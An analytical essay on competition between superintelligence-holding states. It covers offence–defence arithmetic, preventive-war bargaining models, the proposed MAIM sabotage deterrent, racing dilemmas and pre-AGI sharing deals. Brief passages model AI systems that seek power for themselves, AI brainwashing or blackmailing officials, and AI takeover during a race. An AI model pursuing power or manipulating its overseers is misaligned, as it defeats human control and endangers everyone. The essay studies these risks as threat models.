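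If a surprise attack can disable every rival, as this argument assumes, it's unclear why the first owner wouldn't have launched one when it had hardly any rivals. One possible reason is that weapons improve, so an attack that looks too bloody or uncertain in the first year may look easy in the fifth. Another is that destruction is easier than control, so an owner might be able to wreck a rival's cities but not stop others from building AGI. In that case, though, striking first would gain little, and an owner who wanted to survive would have less reason to try it.

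### How small risks add up

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple formula for the danger of spreading catastrophic weapons. If *E* actors each have a probability *P* of using such a weapon in any year, and they act independently, the chance that nobody has used one after *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The median time until catastrophe is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. With an invented chance of 0.1% a year for each actor, the risk grows like this:

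| Actors | Catastrophe within 10 years | Catastrophe within 50 years | Median time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 139 years |
| 20 | 18% | 63% | 35 years |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 7 years |

Sotos, considering engineered diseases, counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, the yearly chance of each doing so would have to be below about one in 26 million for civilisation's median lifespan to exceed a century. Most of them surely could not make and spread such a disease, so the calculation is closer to a warning about cheap weapons than a forecast.

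*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the formula to groups of actors with different probabilities. When the probabilities are small, the total is roughly their sum. If 99 careful actors each have a 0.01% chance a year and one reckless actor has a 5% chance, the total is about 6%, and the reckless actor accounts for more than four fifths of it. Disarming half of the careful actors would only lower the total to about 5.5%.

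The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a catastrophic weapon is possible, in which case each actor has a 0.2% chance a year of using it. Otherwise, nobody can ever build it. Each actor's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but 100 actors would have about a 50% chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe, instead of less than 1%.

Actors also respond to one another. If each actor's yearly chance starts at 0.1% and fear adds 0.01 percentage points for each rival, the combined risk rises only from 0.5% to 0.7% a year for five actors, but from about 10% to 67% for 100. If deterrence instead divides each actor's chance by the number of actors, the combined risk stays roughly the same as actors are added. The table's figures leave out any effect an extra rival has on how the others behave, so they can't show whether wide distribution is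 dangerous.

The claim that even a handful of systems could not coexist indefinitely also depends on the yearly risk staying constant. Five actors in the table start with a combined risk of 0.5% a year. If that risk halved every decade, the chance of a catastrophe would stay below about 10% forever.

### When is attack cheaper than defence?

The offence–defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders must each spend to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) takes this definition from military studies. If a defender must spend $100 million to stop a $1 million attack, the balance favours offence.

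The balance between attack and defense can change as both sides get better. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them at random. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the attacker has about one it can use. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. At 90% the number falls to nine, at 99% to about one, and at 100% to none. In this example, better AI would help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and would help the defender after that.

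Evidence from computer security is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update to an international scientific review, describes a US government competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, but fixed only 61%. An attacker with the same system could have exploited the flaws it found but didn't fix. But attackers usually have to take several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to notice them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in live contests and found no statistically significant difference between them when the defenders also had to keep their systems running. That doesn't prove the two sides were equal. Both results come from 2025 systems much weaker than today's, but they suggest that an advantage for attackers isn't inevitable.

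Defenders may be worse off against physical weapons. A laboratory that could contain one new disease might fail if someone released two at once. A country that could shoot down missiles would still have to search every shipping container for a bomb. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

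Distributing superintelligence widely would be dangerous because an intent-aligned superintelligence would design cheap, highly destructive weapons for any principal who asked. Nuclear deterrence works on governments that have cities to lose and can't easily hide that they launched a missile. It would not work on a small group that released a disease anonymously, or on someone who didn't mind dying. If even one such weapon had no affordable defence, good defences against all the others would not be enough.

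### Will one survive, or several?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest in *The Polarity Problem*. In their simplest model, the first AGI attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares a defence. The first wins if

attack time < defence time + lag

where the lag is how much later the second system starts. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes six, the second system hasn't even started when the attack comes. The time that AGIs need to become dangerous doesn't matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone expects a lag of months and preparation times of days, and therefore puts the chance of a single survivor at 92% or more.

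A more realistic leader would compare what it could win with what it could lose. Suppose it values sole control at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if its chance of success is above 60%. If retaliation lowered the value of failure to −200, the leader would need a chance above about 87%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

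Additional rivals make an attack less attractive because the attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has a 92% chance against each, and the results are independent, its chance of beating two is 85%, which is too low to justify attacking if retaliation would be severe. Even if its loss from failure were only 0, seven rivals would be enough to deter it, since its chance of beating them all is 56%. Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because a system that might be second has more reason to defend itself and less reason to expect its own attack to succeed.

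These models assume that the AI systems seek power for themselves, can't bargain and meet only once. They also assume that a completed defence protects a system forever. Obedient systems would instead act on the values of presidents and executives, who could negotiate and might fear losing their cities far more than they wanted sole control. But a leader who fell behind might worry that any concession would make the next attack easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several survivors would probably be safer for humanity than one, though they accept that a long war between superintelligences could kill people who had no part in it.

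### The case for spreading power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the fullest case that many actors could protect themselves. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

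His example is a plague. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and simple immune boosters by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold cut. A disease as contagious as measles, which one person can pass to about 15 others, would then infect fewer than one new person per case and die out. This depends on nearly everyone having the equipment. If clean air reached only the places where half of infections happen, it would cut the spread by a factor of 1.6. Even with the other two measures, each case would then infect about two people, and the epidemic would grow.

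Buterin thinks an imperfect defence could be enough. An AI or a government that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. He also expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with excellent AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin calls for "differential defensive acceleration", or developing protective technologies faster than destructive ones without giving more power to central authorities. Filters, vaccines and secure software work whoever is in charge. A single protector with universal surveillance might catch more terrorists, but nobody could resist it if it turned bad or made a terrible mistake. But Buterin accepts that where attack is easy, decentralisation brings a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection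 and then staying in charge permanently.

Cutting people off from advanced AI can also leave them defenceless. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) warns that a country without access to the best models could face attackers who have them. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which gave some defenders a head start, but the company decided which ones to trust. Sharing defensive tools more widely would make defenders less dependent on the company's decisions, but attackers could use the same tools to find flaws.

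Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Buterin in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders six months behind the leader would probably lose, because the leader could find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had aligned its AI. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, since an attacker would need years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. They could both be right about different attacks, since a cyberattack, unlike an army of robots, needs no new factories.

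Yudkowsky doubts that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Another commenter, Abram Demski, points out that leading companies train their systems with similar methods and data. If those systems shared a weakness, an attacker that could beat one could beat them all, so having seven rivals would deter it no more than having one.

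Power may not stay spread out by itself, either. In a later essay on the balance of power, Buterin argues that distance and the difficulty of coordinating people used to slow large organisations, while ideas leaked to their smaller rivals. Automation now makes size less of a handicap, and companies can sell products that customers can use but not inspect or change. He wants governments to help spread technology, for instance by banning contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, or by taxing products less if their makers share the technology behind them.

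Rivals that deter one another might still leave everyone else without protection. Three governments with equally strong superintelligences could agree to divide the world between them and never attack each other. Ordinary people would need defences, votes or AI advisers of their own to have any influence over such a deal.

### What would make a balance last?

The offence–defence balance is the most important factor, but a balance of power can survive even when attack is easy. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet nuclear states have avoided war on that scale because the victim could retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike:

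*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Here *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance of destroying the victim's weapons before it can use them. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000, victory must be worth about 1,000 to justify an attack when *π* is 50%, but only about 11 when *π* is 99%. A superintelligence that could find nearly every submarine would therefore make war much more tempting, even if the remaining missiles could destroy several cities.

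The paper argues that this kind of deterrence would fail in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate its rivals in every area and leave them unable to retaliate. That assumption would be false if several superintelligences arrived close together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if deterrence still works after superintelligence arrives, superintelligence doesn't give its owner a decisive military advantage.

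Deterrence also depends on detecting preparations and knowing who made them. Suppose rivals have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret weapons programme. They would have a 93% chance of discovering a programme that lasted a year, but only a 20% chance if it lasted a month. Hidden factories would lower these odds, and inspections would raise them. If the victim couldn't tell who had attacked, an aggressor could provoke a war between two of its rivals. But openness can also make attacks more likely, because in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, uncertainty about exactly who is ahead discourages them.

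A country must retaliate before the attacker can disable its means of doing so. If a cyberattack could shut down a country's command systems within minutes, its leaders might be tempted to let AI retaliate automatically. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone had time to check it. Weapons that can survive an attack are safer, because they let leaders wait. A government with a submarine that nobody can find can retaliate a week later, after confirming that the attack was real and working out who was responsible.

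## Why is peace hard to keep when power shifts quickly?

Rivals with equally strong superintelligences might deter one another, but first they have to get through a period when one is pulling ahead. The state falling behind may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone connected it to AI.

### Why rational governments fight

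War destroys things both sides value, so two governments that agree on their chances of winning should be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, the winner would keep the whole prize from then on, and each side would lose 0.1 a year from the war's damage. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year from fighting, so both would rather split the prize equally and get 0.5 each.

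In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why governments might still fail to agree. One is that they have secrets and reasons to bluff. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought he had about a 50 percent chance of winning if he attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without giving away its plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe assurances alone.

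The other reason is a commitment problem. Both governments may know everything relevant and see a deal that would leave each better off than war, but one of them will later be strong enough to break it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more dangerous.

### The declining state's choice

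Suppose one of the two states is about to fall behind. It would win a war now with probability 0.5, but from next year only with probability 0.1. Fighting now is still worth 0.4 every year. To prevent an attack, the rising state can offer the whole prize this year. But next year the declining state could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so the rising state could take everything without provoking one. Peace is then worth 1 to the declining state this year and nothing afterwards.

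Let *δ* be the weight the declining state gives to each year compared with the year before. War is worth 0.4 × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …), or 0.4/(1 − *δ*). The declining state attacks if this is more than 1, which happens when *δ* is above 0.6. For a government that values next year at 90% of this year, war is worth 4, so it attacks.

The rising state would promise the declining state half the prize for ever, and both would prefer that to war. But the rising state would gain by breaking the promise next year, when it is stronger, and no court could stop it. Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil market could have dictated terms to it.

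### Why speed matters

A slower shift gives the declining state more protection. Suppose its chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over four years, by 0.1 a year. Next year, it could still expect 0.3 a year from fighting, so the rising state would have to give it at least that much. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) to the declining state, which attacks only if *δ* is above about 0.86.

| Years the shift takes | Fall in the chance of winning each year | Declining state attacks if *δ* is above |
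|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

A government with a *δ* of 0.9 would attack if the shift took four years or less, but not if it took eight. The total loss of power is the same in every row.

These figures assume that the rising state takes as much as it can each year without provoking a war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) asks how much the rising state could credibly leave to the other side. In the one-year case, the rising state could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year from war once it was strong. Nobody would believe its promise to accept less than that, but it could credibly give up the other 0.2. Peace would then be worth 1 to the other side this year and 0.2 in each later year, which raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75.

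Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the amount peace saves. In the example, peace saves 0.2 a year, but the amount the rising state can get by force jumps from 0.4 to 0.8. Patient governments will therefore fight even if the rising state offers the most it can credibly promise.

Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell observes that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and kept making concessions. It went to war after becoming more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Similarly, if inspectors proved that a rival was six months from superintelligence, they would clear up any misunderstanding, but the other side might then have no reason left to delay an attack.

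### Striking first and giving ground

Fearon compares two states that would each gain from a surprise attack to a pair of gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose striking first raised either state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. After subtracting 0.1 for the losses from fighting, each would need 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 of the prize to refrain, and they can't both get more than half. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon finds no leaders who reasoned in quite this way, even in 1914, but he thinks even a smaller first-strike advantage makes war more likely because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

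Concessions can also shift power. A country that gives up a mountain pass will be in a weaker position when its rival makes another demand. In one of Fearon's later models, states can keep making such concessions without fighting, so long as each one changes the military balance only slightly. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession would have to raise the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Most sales of AI chips to a rival would be far below this threshold, but a sale that let the rival automate its AI research might not be.

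Fearon also suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. This is why some people want rivals to agree early to share the resources superintelligence would bring.

### Would AI shift power that far?

Fearon himself doubts that AI will cause such a shift between nuclear-armed states. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A nuclear-armed state without AGI could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and, if its rival built excellent missile defences, find other ways to deliver a bomb. Its generals could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let an enemy predict the result. Fearon concludes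 that getting to AGI first wouldn't make it safe to invade a nuclear power, so nobody has good reason to attack a rival's AI projects now. He admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command.

Nuclear weapons would protect a declining state's territory better than its position in the world. The state could still lose allies, markets and influence to a rival with superintelligence, and would have to accept a worse peace. But few governments would risk nuclear war over terms of trade, so if Fearon is right about the technology, his argument considerably weakens the case for attack.

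Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1 faces the same choice as one that is right. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments careless about safety and security. The commitment problem gives another reason to doubt Kreps's suggestion. Openness would reduce misjudgements, but a faster shift in power would make attack more tempting, even to a rival that understood the situation perfectly.

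### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states that fall behind to act against those ahead. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but the proposals show that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider attacking first.

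They propose to turn this fear into a deterrent they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state threatens to disable any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. It wouldn't need to know whether its rival could control a superintelligence, since it would be in danger either way.

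Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default because large data centres are hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it before it opened. If MAIM worked, it would avoid the commitment problem. Rivals would stop a rising state before it became dominant, so it wouldn't have to promise to behave well once it was.

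They don't think the arrangement would stay stable without care. They want governments to spell out which actions would bring which responses, and to put data centres far from cities. Inspectors could separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Some inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that no secrets leak. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The standoff is meant to give states time, and a motive, to set up verified agreements, not to last for decades.

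### What would trigger an attack?

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon. But AI research advances in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, adds that developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and that new tools can make a model more capable after training ends.

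Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that there is a usable line, and that a state should expect sabotage if it lets a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation with full autonomy. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be.

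Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but automated research happens inside a company's own computers, where outsiders can't easily see it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did none of its research with full autonomy in August. A foreign spy agency would have to work out, without the company's records, when that had changed enough to be dangerous.

Poor intelligence about a rival's AI project could lead a government to attack it even when it is harmless. Suppose the project breaches a set limit in 5% of the months in which an agency checks. The agency detects a real breach 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other months. It will raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of months and a false one in 9.5%, so about two in three alarms will be false. The government could wait for a second report, but the faster AI improves, the riskier it is to wait.

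Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that inspections would reduce it. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM. But MIRI's researchers consider the remedy circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening an attack, yet it can't make the threat precise without the information inspections would provide. They suggest drawing the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see. That would make deterrence more practical but also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

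### Hurrying, hiding and hitting back

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Michael Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage would give both sides reason to hurry. He points out that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could probably prevent one, so the leader would try to finish sooner and its rival would want to strike earlier. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

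The leader could also hide or fortify its project. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would help its rivals, because the work would take money and time away from research, and fortifying data centres while refusing inspections would reveal the state's plans. This is a good argument when the defences are concrete bunkers, but it is weaker if progress comes mainly from better software, because a company could then cross the line in a data centre it already had, without building anything a satellite could photograph.

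Even a successful attack might only delay a project. MIRI's researchers note that developers can restart training from an earlier copy of a model. In the war games they describe, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. If the reward is world dominance, a delay may not deter anyone, and states would have to threaten cities or armies instead. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

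Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, since it would slow the rival down and push it towards less dangerous methods. If sabotage spreads a shift in power over eight years instead of one, it can make war less tempting. But if it only postpones a sudden jump from 2028 to 2030, then in 2029 the declining state will face the same choice about whether to go to war.

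Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, disperse and protect their computers to make such attacks less useful, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. This approach conflicts directly with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep the infrastructure vulnerable.

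The choice between them depends largely on the speed of takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He also expects it to take years to turn into military strength. If so, protecting data centres removes a reason to strike first, and neither side needs the power to stop the other. But if one country could become dominant within months, the same protection would shield its project from the only people able to stop it.

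### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a US race to superintelligence from two assumptions behind a common argument for racing. Many supporters of a race say it would be too dangerous to let China get there first. Like them, the paper assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

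If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

- **China might not understand what was at stake.** But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- **The project might stay secret.** This would be difficult, because it would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
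- **China might expect to win.** But then the race would be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse. If China could steal the American project's results, the United States would struggle to stay ahead, but if China couldn't steal them, it would have more reason to attack.

Winning the race would bring two further dangers. Such a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And if engineers did keep control, a system that could defeat any foreign army would also let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country's courts and legislature. They might then end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

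A state could know all this and still race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so the United States builds it. If inspections could cut that 20% risk to 5%, the United States would hold back.

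Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. If *p* is the chance that the other holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%, so even very imperfect inspections could keep the peace.

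The 11% figure depends on the invented payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12, each would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is the prisoner's dilemma that many supporters of racing have in mind. Shared dangers could still change the payoffs in that case. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

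If alignment succeeds, loss of control is no longer a reason to avoid racing. The remaining reasons are the risk of war and the concentration of power at home. Concentration of power may not deter the people who decide whether to race, because a president who would control the superintelligence might see the extra power as a benefit, even though it would harm citizens. The risk of war is a stronger reason, because an attack would threaten leaders and citizens alike.

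The game also has states choose restraint only once, while real states would have to keep choosing it for years. An agreement that was safe at first could fail a few years later if better software let a country build superintelligence with far fewer chips, because the country might finish before inspectors noticed.

### An attempt to put odds on the outcome

One forum writer has tried to estimate how this competition will end. The writer gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to make one nation dominant, and a one-third chance that it will aim for a world where several nations share power. The estimate also depends on how likely each attempt is to avoid an existential catastrophe, one that destroys or disempowers humanity.

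| Attempt | Chance of attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 7/12, or about 58%, is the chance of catastrophe. This result depends heavily on the inputs, which are all one author's judgement. If the chances of the two attempts were swapped, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 42%.

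The multiplication also assumes that any attempt that avoids catastrophe achieves its goal. But the same writer describes a country that secretly tries to become dominant, gets caught and has to join a shared project. The table omits this case, in which a unipolar attempt has a multipolar outcome. The writer also thinks the most likely catastrophe is an AI takeover while nations compete, so the 58% is a poor guide to the danger that would remain if alignment succeeded.

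### Politics at home

All these models treat a state as a single person who wants power and security. Real governments answer to voters, companies, generals and rival politicians, who may restrain them more than foreign competition drives them. A president who wanted to bomb a Chinese data centre would have to explain to the public why a milestone in AI research was worth a war. Protests against data centres could also slow a country's AI programme, making its rise more gradual and less frightening to other countries.

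Current behaviour gives this objection some support. Mazarr observes that neither the United States nor China acts as if a sudden shift in power were close. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts reportedly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that their behaviour could change if one side came to expect a strategic defeat.

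But domestic politics can also make war more likely. In July 1914, Germany's chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria's plans against Serbia, partly because the Social Democrats might have turned against him if Germany looked like the aggressor. According to Fearon, this helped mislead Britain, which may have delayed a firm warning until it was hard for anyone to back down. In Powell's account, a country may also fight when a united government would have made a deal, because its factions can't trust one another to share the gains from peace.

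Domestic restraint can also slow AI in only one country. If American voters blocked new data centres while China kept building, American AI would advance more slowly, but the balance of power might shift faster, with the United States as the declining state.

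## Could rivals agree beforehand to share the outcome?

Rivals may find it easier to agree to share the gains from superintelligence before they know which of them will win. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell one after the house has burned down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. If each might either gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose almost everything, both could prefer a guaranteed share. Once one is sure to win, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

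### What is a guaranteed share worth?

In Forethought's example, each country controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. If 1 unit is worth 0 and 10 units are worth 1, then 10,000 units are worth 4. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as getting 100 units for certain, whereas an equal split would give each country 5,000.

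Both countries can prefer an equal split even when one is more likely to win. If the United States wins with probability *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it, while an equal share of 5,000 units is worth about 3.7. It therefore prefers the equal split as long as *p* is below about 0.92. China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it prefers the split as long as *p* is above about 0.08. Outside that range the countries can still make a deal, but the likely winner would need more than half.

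| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received the least it would accept. On average it shrinks as the countries learn more, even if one is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus about 8,400. Next year's news will move that chance to either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 879 or about 9,700, for an average of about 5,300. The United States might still want to wait for a stronger bargaining position, but China could offer it a larger share now to compensate it for not waiting.

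### Do leaders value resources this way?

The result depends heavily on assuming logarithmic utility. If a country values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it, so it gains nothing from an equal split. Utility that grows with the square root of resources gives an intermediate result.

| Utility grows with | Value of the even gamble | US chances at which an equal split suits both |
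|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of resources | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| The square root of resources | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| Resources themselves | 5,000.5 | None |

Logarithmic utility reasonably describes what most citizens want. The first few hundred units might provide safety and excellent medicine, while the last few thousand might provide galaxies that few people care about. But a leader who wants to spread an ideology to as many star systems as possible might value each one as much as the last. Someone who wants to dominate for its own sake might value sole control more than twice as much as half, and so prefer the gamble. Leaders also don't bear the whole loss. A president who agreed to give up half the future would face critics at once, while one who gambled might have left office before the country lost.

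Even ambitious leaders have a reason to share, because competing could destroy some of what they hope to win. If a war or a reckless race destroyed a fifth of the winner's gains, a 50% chance of winning would be worth about 4,000 units to a country that values every unit equally, so it would prefer to share and get 5,000.

Overconfidence would not always prevent a deal. With logarithmic utility, both countries would accept an equal split even if each thought it had a 90% chance of winning, but with square-root utility, both would refuse if each put its chance above 70%. According to Mazarr, American officials already assume that their country can stay ahead.

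### Is a deal behind the veil fair?

Philosophers and economists have long used this kind of uncertainty to think about fairness. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered people who choose how to organise society without knowing which position they will occupy. He showed that if they maximise expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. John Rawls later argued that people behind such a "veil of ignorance" would instead protect whoever ended up worst off. Both rules favour the equal split in Forethought's example, which gives the two countries a combined utility of 7.4 instead of 4 and leaves the worse-off country with 5,000 units instead of 1.

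But the veil in this example is thin. American and Chinese leaders may not know which of them will win, but they know they don't govern Brazil or India, so they could divide everything fairly between themselves and leave nothing for anyone else. Forethought still thinks two powers would be better for the world than one, since people could compare the two systems and perhaps move between them.

### What would make the winner keep its promise?

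A reader of Forethought's summary *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that powerful parties have often broken deals. *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum essay on agreements made before AGI, gives the example of Ukraine, which gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons in return for security assurances that Russia later violated. Rivals making a deal about AGI would face the same commitment problem, with much more at stake.

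In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons to doubt a future winner's promises. Its power will change, so a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial later. Its intentions may change too, because new leaders may take charge or the current ones may come to want dominance. Gestures of goodwill that require large sacrifices don't help much. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it would make the same gestures and wait.

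A state could instead hand over a deposit that it would lose if it broke the deal. In Forethought's example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 5,000 units to the winner, but each country has only 10 when it signs.

The deal doesn't have to be perfectly secure, though. Suppose a country that tries to break it and fails is left with 1 unit. If the country has logarithmic utility, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 92%. If it values every unit equally, it should try at anything above 50%. If the other side has logarithmic utility and even odds of winning without a deal, it should sign if it thinks the deal has more than a 54% chance of holding, even if betrayal would leave it with 1 unit.

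Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can make any country dominant, whether the United States will achieve that dominance, and whether it would then threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, it would put the risk to its survival at one in eight. Several modest assurances might then be enough to dissuade it from attacking.

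### Growing in step

The two countries could agree to grow at the same rate and retaliate against small breaches before they become large. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons worked partly this way, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. Forethought says such an agreement can work only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

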